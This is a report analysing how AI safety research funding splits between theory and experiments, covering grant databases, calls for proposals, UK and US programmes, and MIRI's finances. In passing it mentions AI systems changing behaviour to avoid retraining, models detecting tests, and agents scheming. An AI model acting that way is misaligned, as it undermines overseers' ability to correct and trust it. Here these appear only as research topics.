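The database count included about three quarters of the money for benchmarks but only about a third of the rest. The categories do not match exactly. Berger's $25 million covers benchmarks for agents, and the remaining $25 million may include other evaluations, so evaluations could account for more than half of the total. The database count also included fieldbuilding, which Berger's total for research projects probably leaves out, so the database probably missed even more of the other technical work than these fractions suggest.

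Replacing the projection with Berger's $25 million reduces the estimated fall in non-evaluation funding since 2022 from 83% to about 60%. This is only a rough check because it mixes two sources. The fall is still large, but the widely repeated 83% figure probably overstates it.

The total is small enough that a few grants could decide the shares. At Open Philanthropy's average grant size, $28 million is only about 17 grants. One more grant of $11 million for anything other than evaluations would have lowered the evaluations' share from 68% to 49%. Counting grants may also give a very different split from counting money. If a funder made five grants of $3.8 million for evaluations and 25 grants of $360,000 for other work, evaluations would receive 68% of the money but only 17% of the grants.

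Calls for proposals make this worse because they bunch similar grants together. A funder that ran a large call for evaluations one year and an equally large one for theory the next would seem to drop theory in the first year and evaluations in the second, although its spending over the two years was split evenly between them. It would be safer to average over several years, or at least to recalculate the share without the largest call.

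### Funding by research agenda

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* approaches the question from the recipients' side. For each agenda it lists "publicly-announced funding" for 2023 and 2024, where the compilers could find any. Adding up the stated figures gives:

| Part of the review | Sum of stated figures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | $3.8 million | No figure for several agendas, including natural abstractions and corrigibility |
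| Interpretability | $3.9 million, or $4.6 million with Timaeus | No figure for mechanistic interpretability, only "Millions" |
| Evaluations | No figure for the main entry | The compilers guess "Tens of millions?" |

(Natural abstractions is the idea that many different minds will learn similar concepts, and corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.)

Summing only the agendas with funding figures tends to make theory look larger than it is compared with interpretability and evaluations. The totals for theory and interpretability are almost equal, but the interpretability total comes from small or specialised efforts, such as EleutherAI's at $2.6 million, and omits the main body of work. Large agendas receive money from many funders and from AI companies, so nobody announces one total. Funding for a small theory group with a couple of grants is much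 easier to add up.

The theory sum also includes at least $581,000 for work that the compilers describe as now mostly empirical. This work grew out of shard theory, which tries to explain a mind's values as a collection of separate influences. Without this work, the sum is $3.3 million. Over 90% of that went to two organizations, with $1.7 million for the Alignment Research Center and $1.3 million for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict involving AI systems.

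Agent foundations received very little of the funding. The three agent foundations agendas with funding figures are Vanessa Kosoy's ($123,000), Alex Altair's ($60,000), and a proposal for giving an AI system a fully formal goal ($55,000). Together they received $238,000 over two years, about enough for one modest full-time salary.

Far more money went to organisations that do several kinds of research. The review lists $10.3 million for FAR.AI, $9.8 million for the Center for AI Safety and $4.9 million for Apollo Research. Together they received $25 million, more than six times the $3.8 million counted as theory. The review does not divide this money by research agenda, so the share that went to theory is unknown, and some of the Center for AI Safety's money also pays for advocacy. If one tenth of the $25 million went to theory, the theory total would rise by about two thirds, to $6.3 million.

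The review's lists of funders are more useful than its sums for identifying who pays for theory. Of the fourteen agendas in its theory section, the review lists EA Funds or its Long-Term Future Fund as a funder of six and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder of five. It lists Open Philanthropy for only one, the work descended from shard theory, and that money came indirectly through MATS, a training programme. A study of Open Philanthropy's database alone would therefore miss most of the donors who pay for theory. It could correctly show that the largest funder gave theorists little directly, but that funder's portfolio should not be treated as a sample of the whole field.

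### Booking dates and double counting

The way a compiler records a multi-year grant can create a trend that has nothing to do with what researchers did. In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. A compiler can record this grant as $11 million in 2021 and nothing afterwards, or as $2.2 million in each year from 2021 to 2025. The Overview gives the grant as a reason why Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary so much.

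To see the effect, suppose funders also gave $20 million a year to other technical research and $2 million of that went to theory. The theory share then depends on both the booking method and the label for the Center:

| | 2021 | Each year from 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, grant booked at once | $31 million | $20 million |
| Total, grant spread over five years | $22.2 million | $22.2 million |
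| Theory share if the Center counts as theory, booked at once | 42% | 10% |
| Theory share if the Center counts as theory, spread | 19% | 19% |
| Theory share if the Center counts as empirical, booked at once | 6% | 10% |
| Theory share if the Center counts as empirical, spread | 9% | 9% |

Nothing changes from year to year in this example, but booking the whole grant in one year can make theory appear to lose three quarters of its share, or to gain share if the grant has the other label. The same problem could affect the fall since 2022 in Open Philanthropy's grants for work other than evaluations. If some of the grants at the 2022 peak covered several years, their recipients still had money to spend in 2024.

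Farquhar tried to count money when recipients spent it rather than when funders awarded it. The Future of Life Institute awarded its first grants in 2015, but he assumed that recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remainder later. University administration takes time, and projects start slowly. He based the percentages on the grants as a group and warned that they would be wrong for individual ones. Even so, an approximate schedule is usually better than award dates for measuring research activity, though award dates are better for studying what funders were deciding at the time.

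Comparing grants that cover different lengths of time also requires converting them to yearly amounts. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, which it described as more than double its support over the previous four. That is about $22.7 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year before, so annual support rose to more than 2.6 times its former level.

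When one funder gives through another, it also matters which funder's total a compiler reduces to avoid counting the money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and the Overview subtracts such transfers from Open Philanthropy's total. This is the better choice because the Long-Term Future Fund's records describe the final projects, while Open Philanthropy's record describes only a grant to another fund. Subtracting the money from the Long-Term Future Fund's total instead would give the same combined total but lose the information about which grants were for theory.

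Double counting is easy to miss when money passes through several organisations. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy supported a strategy research centre at the Future of Humanity Institute through the Future of Life Institute. Farquhar listed the centre once, under the organisation that did the work, and said that he might not have caught every such case. Recipients' announcements can also cause double counting. FAR.AI announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025 from several funders. Open Philanthropy's grant of $28.7 million that September probably makes up nearly all of that sum, so adding the announcement to the funders' own totals would almost double FAR.AI's apparent funding.

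Late or missing records are harder to correct. The database count for 2024 was lower than Berger's total partly because its author compiled it before the year ended, and funders often publish grants some time after approving them. Comparing nearly complete records for 2022 with incomplete records for 2024 will exaggerate any fall. A fair comparison would use each year's records as they stood a fixed time after that year ended, such as two years.

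Some grants never enter the database. Berger explained that it generally excludes money that Open Philanthropy advises other donors to give. Such donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from them, more than twice as much as the year before and about a fifth of its total giving of around $1 billion. If these donors preferred either empirical or theoretical work, shares calculated from the database would be biased, and the bias would grow as they gave more.

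### The totals for 2025 and 2026

The largest funder's commitments have grown so fast since 2024 that older shares are a poor guide to current spending. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

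These totals cover more than technical research. Berger's $50 million for 2024 would be about 30% of that year's $168 million. Coefficient Giving gives no comparable figure for research alone in its account of the later years. At the same 30%, technical research would have received about $105 million in 2025 and $300 million in 2026, but there is little reason to expect the share to stay constant during such rapid growth.

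The theory share in 2026 may depend mainly on how a classifier treats one recipient, Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported in July that Berger called the grant Coefficient Giving's biggest for technical AI safety so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites applications from both theorists and empirical researchers, and Timaeus, now part of Resolution, also does both kinds of work. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, a secondary news report, Resolution wants to build "semiautomated alignment theory" and do rigorous experiments.

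This grant can be grouped with two others from Coefficient Giving: $70 million for Redwood Research, whose work is mostly empirical, and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which aims to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Counting the institute as theory is a guess, because mathematicians can also do experiments, but the choice makes little difference.

| Treatment of Resolution | Theory's share of the three grants |
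|---|---|
| All theory | 71% |
| Half theory | 38% |
| All empirical | 4% |

These three grants are only part of the portfolio, and large grants to evaluators and other empirical groups could bring theory's overall share back down. But even if only a tenth of Resolution's money pays for theorists, that is $16 million, about four times the total for theory in the 2024 review. Spending on theory is therefore probably rising sharply in dollars, even if its share is not.

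According to NeuronFeed, Resolution's grant consists of $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on it meeting hiring targets and computing needs. If that is right, a cautious compiler would enter $108 million now and add the rest later. A spending record would also show how many theorists Resolution had hired, which would be a much better guide than its name or founding announcement.

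Recent rounds from the smaller funders do not show how funding divides between theoretical and empirical research. Manifund counts 89 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, the latest full year that can be classified because the fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations between September and November. The $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory was 0.4% of the 2025 total. This is a minimum for theory's share of the round, but other recipients may also employ theorists, and much of the round was not for technical research.

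Jaan Tallinn's current priorities include certification of data centres, liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. If he moves money from technical research to policy, funding for theorists could fall without changing theory's share of technical research funding, because empirical researchers would lose money too.

The most serious gap in the records is at the Long-Term Future Fund. It planned to give $8.4 million in 2024, of which more than $5 million would probably have gone to AI safety. Manifund's compilers later put its AI safety giving at only about $3 million a year and noted that it had not published a payout report for a long time. Since this fund or its parent supported six of the review's fourteen theory agendas, its unreported grants probably include more theory than an equal amount of unreported grants from Coefficient Giving would. Some of the apparent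 decline in funding for theorists could therefore be due to funders reporting fewer of their grants.

### Neglect, or a lack of good applications

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* argues that Coefficient Giving relies too much on "legible signals of worthiness" and too little on its own understanding of the research. Its author looked briefly at about five years of the funder's grants and thought the earlier ones were better. Its main recommendation is that the funder hire some of the few people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits.

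The funder has explained its low spending differently. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had limited technical funding. He added that the organisation had looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Berger later agreed that spending in 2024 had been "too slow", and blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, moved to other work that year, and Favaloro took over after a search for a senior outsider failed. The funder then hired more grantmakers and opened a $40 million call for proposals.

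These replies mostly explain why technical research as a whole received so little, not why theory received less than evaluations. They are also compatible with the criticism, because if theory is harder to assess, a staff shortage would hurt theory more than it hurt experiments, even if nobody decided that theory was less valuable.

Berger expected technical research to become more useful because the newest models were becoming capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous AI and try out countermeasures. This reason favors experiments, and someone who accepts it would want theory's share of funding to fall. A theorist could answer that researchers may learn little about much more capable models from experiments on present ones. Grant records cannot resolve that disagreement, but they can show that the funder had a reason for its choice other than failing to understand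 theory.

Coefficient Giving's grants in 2026 weaken the claim that it now neglects theory. It approved the grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, and its largest technical grant went to an organisation that is recruiting theorists. Neither grant is much evidence of how the funder treated earlier applicants, or of how it treats people who work alone on agent foundations.

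Records of rejected applications would help show whether funders neglect theory or few theorists apply. The Overview reports that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another, but it does not give separate rates for theory and experiments.

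## What calls for proposals and government programmes show

Funders publish a call for proposals before they know who will apply, so the call is good evidence of what they want to fund. The list of awards shows what they did fund, which can differ a lot from what they wanted even when they judge every proposal fairly.

Suppose a fraction *a* of the proposals are theoretical. Let *r* be the theorists' success rate divided by the experimenters', and *g* the average theoretical grant divided by the average empirical one. Theory's share of the money awarded is

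*arg* / (*arg* + 1 − *a*).

In a hypothetical call, half the topics are theoretical, but only 30% of the proposals are. If theorists ask for half as much money per proposal and succeed equally often, theory gets 18% of the money. If they also succeed half as often, it gets 10%. A call can also affect *a*, because researchers are less likely to write a proposal on a topic that the funder seems not to want.

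### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) shows the funder's preferences unusually clearly. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and had more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas and starred its eight favourites. It marked three others with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for them and that applicants with a choice should pick something else.

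Under a strict rule, an area is theoretical only if researchers in it would mainly produce theory. A looser rule also includes any area where a mainly theoretical project could plausibly qualify.

| Area | Strict rule | Looser rule | Funder's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Theoretical | Theoretical | None |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Theoretical | Theoretical | High bar |
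| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Empirical | Theoretical | Favourite |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Empirical | Theoretical | High bar |

Inductive biases are what lead a training process to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. White-box estimation means predicting very rare behaviour from a network's structure, and the Alignment Research Center also works on it. Open Philanthropy called this topic a favourite for people with strong theoretical backgrounds, but much of the work it suggested is testing methods against benchmarks.

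Theory makes up 10% of the areas under the strict rule and 19% under the looser one. Of the 17 areas that are empirical under both rules, seven are favourites and only one has a high bar.

The detailed guide from Open Philanthropy (2025) does not give agent foundations its own area. It puts research on the nature of agency under conceptual clarity and says that the funder "may also be interested" in it, preferably with links to experiments. For example, it suggests testing methods for identifying agents in simulated environments where some agency emerges. The funder sets a high bar because it thinks the topic has attracted more intellectual interest than its tractability justifies, and because it may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones.

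The second reason supports the critics who say that Open Philanthropy has trouble assessing conceptual work. But its doubts about its own expertise were not limited to theory. It gives the same two reasons, in almost the same words, for its high bar on more transparent architectures, an area in which researchers would design and train new language models.

A high bar also makes it harder to interpret a shortage of good theoretical applications. Theorists who followed the funder's advice would have applied in another area or not at all, so the call itself would partly explain a low number of theoretical proposals.

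Open Philanthropy explained its general preference for experiments. It thought researchers should answer questions about existing models by experiment wherever possible, but that some questions, such as those about every possible input, need theory. It expected theory to become more necessary as models improved. It still required theorists to check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims. A grant in the most theoretical area could therefore pay for quite a lot of experimental work, which makes the grant harder to classify as theoretical or empirical.

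The 21 areas had no separate budgets. If the $40 million had been split equally among them, theory would have received $3.8 million under the strict rule or $7.6 million under the looser one. The funder warned that the list favoured areas its evaluators already knew. It also ran a separate call for better evaluations of capabilities, so theory made up a smaller share of all the work it invited than of these 21 areas.

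The awards were much larger than the plan. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped its technical AI safety giving grow from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total covers more than 200 grants, including some made outside the call. If the call had spent $40 million, it would account for about a quarter of the year's giving, and the list of areas might not describe the rest well. For example, the $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI was nearly six times the top of the call's typical range, and it made up 18% of the $157 million if all of it belongs in that total.

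In the letter, Berger repeats his view that better models favour experimental research. He adds that the main limits on progress had become money and talent, rather than a lack of useful research paradigms. Theory may therefore have received even less than the list of areas suggests. Checking this would require sorting the individual grants, because neither the number of areas nor the yearly total shows how much went to theorists.

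### The Alignment Project

The UK government's main call for alignment research was much more open to theory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a fund of over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, or about $36 million.

Most of the backers' contributions are not public, but OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists the same contribution as $7.5 million and says the company wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

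UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the call into 11 fields, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes their order as running roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. With the strict rule from above, they can be sorted as follows:

| Mainly theoretical | Could be either | Mainly empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | Probabilistic methods | Cognitive science |
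| Computational complexity theory | Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | Interpretability |
| Economic theory and game theory | | Benchmark design and evaluation |
| Learning theory | | Post-training and elicitation |
| | | AI control |

Theory makes up 36% of the fields on AISI's list, or 55% if the two that fall between theoretical and empirical work count as theory, compared with 10% to 19% of the areas in Open Philanthropy's call. AISI says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. The list therefore reflects its judgement of what other funders were missing, and AISI might not want AI safety funders as a whole to divide their money this way.

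The economics section is a good example of the theory UK AISI wanted, because a researcher could work on its questions for years without running a language model. It draws on models of persuasion, in which a sender chooses what information to reveal to influence a receiver. Here the sender is an AI system and the receiver is a person. Economists usually treat the sender's aims as fixed, but AISI points out that people can change an AI system's aims by retraining it in response to what it does. An AI that knew this might behave differently to avoid being changed. AISI asks how that would affect a debate between AI systems, and whether people could set rules that get useful information out of a system they know to be deceptive.

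None of the 11 fields is called agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy's project might fit under learning theory, but a theorist who wanted to study what an agent is would have no obvious field to apply under.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than one in 13. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000.

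Public descriptions of six of the projects give some idea of the mix. AISI describes three in its announcement, Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E) describes two more, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen describes the sixth.

| Project | What the researchers plan to do | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design (Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues) | Model the incentives and information around deployed AI systems | Theoretical |
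| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Benjamin Van Roy) | Model how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Theoretical |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (John Duchi and colleagues) | Study what data agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences | Unclear |
| Precision optimisation (Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli) | Develop a more predictable training method and test it at scale | Unclear |
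| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Build a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Probably empirical |
| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute) | Study whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Empirical |

Between two and four of the six are theoretical, consistent with the mix of fields in the call. But the six are not a random sample, and AISI chose its three to illustrate the range of the portfolio. AISI has published the full list of awardees, so someone could label all 60.

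Precision optimisation shows why the labelling would take some care, since someone who read only the title might label it as mathematics. Silverstein and Ganguli use a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so in principle they can predict where training will end up. That prediction is theoretical, but most of the planned work is to find out whether the method performs well on large models and whether its predictability helps to steer them.

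In February 2026, AISI expected to open applications for a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A compiler who relied on the February announcement might have counted UK government funding for a round that may never run.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of the alignment team that ran the Alignment Project were among the founders of Resolution, and more of that team have since joined. Resolution's only funding so far is a philanthropic grant from Coefficient Giving, and Resolution plans to pass on a small part of it to outside researchers. A graph of funding by source could therefore show public support for theory falling and philanthropic support rising, partly because the same people had changed employers.

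### Programmes for provable safety

Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme, is harder to classify. It was announced in 2024 by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, puts the programme's original budget at £59 million ($79 million). This figure is the amount ARIA intended to spend.

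Safeguarded AI takes the guaranteed-safe approach, so its budget could pay for several kinds of work. New mathematics for writing safety specifications would count as theory under almost any rule. Software that checks proofs might not, and neither would a trial of it on a practical problem. Counting the whole budget as theory would likely overstate theory funding, while counting none of it would miss some of the most mathematical work in AI safety.

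A single grant from the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme can pay for both theoretical and empirical work. For example, a researcher might prove that a robot's controller will never exceed a speed limit and then test the controller on a real robot. Classified by main product, the proof is theoretical and the test is empirical. Neither has to involve the very capable future systems that agent foundations research is about. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the programme's $20 million, so only $15 million should count as government money.

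### Grants from AI companies

AI companies' calls for outside research have mostly been for empirical work. The AI Safety Fund, supported by philanthropists and the companies in the Frontier Model Forum, gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. None of these subjects is theoretical. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from their visible behaviour.

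Some of the fund's grants may not be for technical AI safety research. The California Institute of Technology, for example, is using AI to detect dangerous biological proteins, which could prevent a disaster but does not make AI systems behave as intended. Counting such grants would lower the theory share, but the change would not reflect how safety researchers divide their time.

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in fast grants for research on aligning systems more capable than people. The suggested topics included interpretability and whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, both of which researchers mostly study by experiment. OpenAI's later gift to the Alignment Project probably did more for theorists. If the $7.5 million were spread evenly across the project's 11 fields, between $2.7 million and $4.1 million would go to theory.

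The table puts the programmes together. The fourth column counts topics rather than money.

| Programme | Amount | Years | Share of topics open to theory | Share awarded to theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call | $40 million planned | 2025 | 10% to 19% | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | 2025–2026 | 36% to 55% | Two to four of six described projects |
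| Safeguarded AI | £59 million ($79 million) budgeted | From 2024 | High if formal verification counts | Unknown |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | 2023–2024 | Depends on formal verification | Unknown |
| AI Safety Fund, one round | Over $5 million | 2024–2025 | None of four subjects | Probably little or none |
| OpenAI's fast grants | $10 million | From 2023 | Low | Unknown |

### Whether public programmes outweigh philanthropy

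Even at its launch, the Alignment Project was large by philanthropic standards, with £15 million (about $20 million) in funding. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, calculated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But the $12 million covers one year, while some of the project's grants last two, and neither figure covers only theoretical research.

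Any comparison of theory funding depends on what counts as theory. The next table assumes that the theoretical share of the Alignment Project's money equals the share of its fields that are clearly theoretical, and it counts all of the project's money as public. For 2023 and 2024, it uses the sums from the shallow review, which are minimums. For 2026, it counts the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute plus 10% to 50% of Resolution's $160 million.

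| What counts as theory | Public programmes, 2023–2026 | Philanthropy, 2023–2024 | Philanthropy, large grants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | No money set aside | $0.2 million | Unknown |
| Also complexity theory, game theory and learning theory | $13 million | $3.8 million | $26 million to $90 million |
| Also formal verification | Up to $107 million | Up to $8.8 million | $26 million to $90 million |

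If only agent foundations counts as theory, then on this evidence the public programmes do not provide more theory funding than philanthropy, because none of them set money aside for agent foundations. Most of the visible funding comes from a few small philanthropic grants.

If complexity theory and similar fields count as theory, the Alignment Project alone provides $13 million, more than three times the philanthropic total that the shallow review found for 2023 and 2024. Without OpenAI's part it would provide about $10 million, which is still much more than that total. Resolution's founders brought AISI's work on debate and Timaeus's work on learning theory with them, so a count that includes the Alignment Project's theorists has to include Resolution's too. This reverses the comparison in 2026, when philanthropy provides twice as much as the public programme even at the low end of the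 range.

Including formal verification could put public programmes back ahead of philanthropy, but only if most of Safeguarded AI counts as theory. The public total of $107 million includes that programme's entire budget and all of the US government's $15 million. If only a quarter of Safeguarded AI's budget counts, the public total falls to $48 million. Philanthropy would exceed that if slightly less than a quarter of Resolution's grant paid for theory.

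## What the accounts of single-agenda organisations show

General support grants are hard to sort when the recipient does several kinds of research. If the recipient does only one kind, a compiler can assign its whole budget to that kind without reading grant descriptions. Accounts from these single-agenda organisations also show how much they spent, which grant databases do not record.

American charities report their finances to the tax authority each year on Form 990, and the news organisation ProPublica republishes the figures in a free database. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a charity with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can use a shorter form, and one with revenue under $50,000 only has to confirm that it still exists. British companies file accounts with Companies House, though small ones can leave out their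 profit and loss account. Private American companies usually publish no accounts, so outsiders rely on what these companies announce when they raise money.

Form 990 gives separate figures for income, spending and net assets (what an organisation owns minus what it owes, or roughly its reserves). The three are connected:

reserves at year end = reserves at the start + income − spending + gains on investments it still holds.

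Income is better evidence of what donors gave in a particular year, and spending of how much work the organisation did. In 2024, for example, MIRI received $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million. Its net assets fell by only $4.4 million, probably because its investments rose in value.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI was the main home of agent foundations for a long time, so its budget is the obvious source for a long record of theory funding. The financial columns below come from its tax returns, and the last column is based on MIRI's own account of its history.

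| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Main focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $2.3 million | Agent foundations |
| 2016 | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | $3.1 million | Agent foundations |
| 2017 | $5.9 million | $2.1 million | $7.6 million | New, engineering-heavy research |
| 2018 | $5.7 million | $3.7 million | $8.9 million | New, engineering-heavy research |
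| 2019 | $4.8 million | $6.1 million | $8.6 million | New, engineering-heavy research |
| 2020 | $7.8 million | $7.7 million | $9.6 million | New, engineering-heavy research |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million | Search for a new strategy |
| 2022 | $1.9 million | $5.3 million | $23.8 million | Search for a new strategy |
| 2023 | $1.9 million | $6.9 million | $19.7 million | Policy and communications |
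| 2024 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million | Policy and communications |

The 2016 spending agrees with Seb Farquhar's separate estimate of $1.75 million. MIRI's own totals can differ slightly from its returns. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) puts 2018 spending at just over $3.75 million, about 2% more than the return, partly because accountants treat an office renovation as an asset that loses value over time rather than as an immediate expense.

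MIRI's income fell by 93% in 2022, but its spending fell by only 22%. It was living on its reserves and had not run a fundraiser since 2019, so its low income is weak evidence of whether donors would have paid for more theory if it had asked.

Two gifts of cryptocurrency made up more than three quarters of MIRI's contributions in 2021. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous investor gave $15.6 million, and Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave $4.4 million. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million only from 2025. MIRI's agent foundations team had left by then, so more than a third of the gift could not have paid for that team, although someone compiling funding data might count the whole gift as theory funding in 2021.

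Open Philanthropy was MIRI's other main supporter. It first gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, "despite strong reservations about MIRI's research", according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy was not convinced that MIRI's approach was valuable compared with other research directions, and found its technical quality hard to judge. But it went on to grant $3.75 million over three years in 2017, $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

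These grants total $14.6 million, about half of what MIRI spent from 2016 to 2021. That is consistent with Open Philanthropy's stated aim of supporting about half of MIRI's annual budget. Critics who say Open Philanthropy neglects theory because it can't assess theoretical work therefore have to explain why it supported MIRI so heavily until 2020.

The recorded amount of a grant can also differ between sources. Good Ventures lists the 2020 grant at $6.24 million rather than $7.7 million, perhaps because another donor supplied the difference.

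### How much of MIRI's spending was theory

MIRI spent about $48.5 million from 2015 to 2024. It spent $3.4 million of that, or 7%, in the two years when agent foundations was its main focus. The true amount for agent foundations is higher, because that work continued alongside other projects until 2024, but counting the whole $48.5 million would overstate it badly.

The programme that MIRI began in 2017 is the hardest part to classify. Its researchers wanted to find new foundations for AI that did not depend on the usual way of training neural networks, which required software as well as mathematics. They did not experiment on existing models, so the work does not fit easily under empirical research, but its main product may not have been theory either. MIRI kept most of the results private. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, writes that the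 project had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

Some of MIRI's spending was not for research. In 2018, it spent about $170,000 on nine interns and about $300,000 on getting and renovating an office, and it ran eight workshops for computer scientists who might want to work on alignment. In 2020, the year of its highest spending, it also paid to move staff out of Berkeley because of the pandemic. A MIRI employee has said that it does not publish complete lists of its outputs and budget, so outsiders have to guess how much went to each kind of work.

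The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explains that Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but grew more pessimistic about its work producing significant results in time, because AI capabilities had advanced so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered but decided against giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal and administrative services and raise its own money.

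Lack of money probably does not explain why MIRI ended its theory programme, the best known in AI safety. MIRI had $19.7 million at the end of 2023, enough for almost three years of spending at that year's rate. The programme seems to have ended because the people at MIRI who had backed it changed their minds, so its closure is weak evidence that funders had turned against theory.

Form 990 lists the pay of the best-paid employees, which can be used to estimate roughly how much of a mixed budget goes to theorists. Two members of the team, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, received about $822,000 in pay and benefits from MIRI in 2024, an eighth of its spending. MIRI spent at least this much on the team, but the figure may overstate how much research the two did that year, because they worked there for only six months of it and the sum may include severance pay.

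### MIRI's money since 2024

MIRI's budget has stayed large, but very little of it now pays for technical research. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, when its largest project was promoting a book about the danger of AI systems more capable than people. Its median projection for 2026 is about $8 million:

| Category | Projected for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outreach | $3.2 million |
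| Operations | $2.6 million |
| Research | $2.3 million |

Even the research line is mostly for work on governance, such as how countries could monitor an agreement to halt AI development. MIRI still supports "a small amount" of technical alignment research but does not give a sum. These projections may also be wrong. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year, but its tax return later showed $6.5 million.

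Donations have recovered too. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Donors gave this $16.3 million mainly to warn the public and policymakers, but a compiler who still labelled MIRI "agent foundations" would record it all as funding for theory. The total is more than 100 times the $140,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

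*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of organisations and their staff, sensibly ends MIRI's entry as a technical organisation in 2024 and starts a new one under advocacy.

### The Alignment Research Center and smaller theory groups

The Alignment Research Center's accounts need a similar correction. In 2022 it employed both theorists and the evaluations team that later became the independent organisation METR. Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center*, a summary of its tax data, gives income of $4.5 million and expenses of $1.4 million for that year. Classifying the Center by its present research would wrongly count all $1.4 million as theory.

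After the evaluations team left, the Center's whole research budget should be easier to count as theory, once a compiler subtracts a large grant from its total spending. Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, another summary of the Center's returns, records a single grant of $4.5 million in 2024. Grantable does not name the recipient, but it may have been METR. If so, adding up both organisations' full spending could count the same money twice, as theory when the Center granted it and as evaluations when METR spent it.

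The Center's total assets fell by half in 2024, from about $7.4 million to $3.7 million, but without the grant they would probably have risen. The fall therefore does not mean that the theorists were running out of donors or spending unusually heavily.

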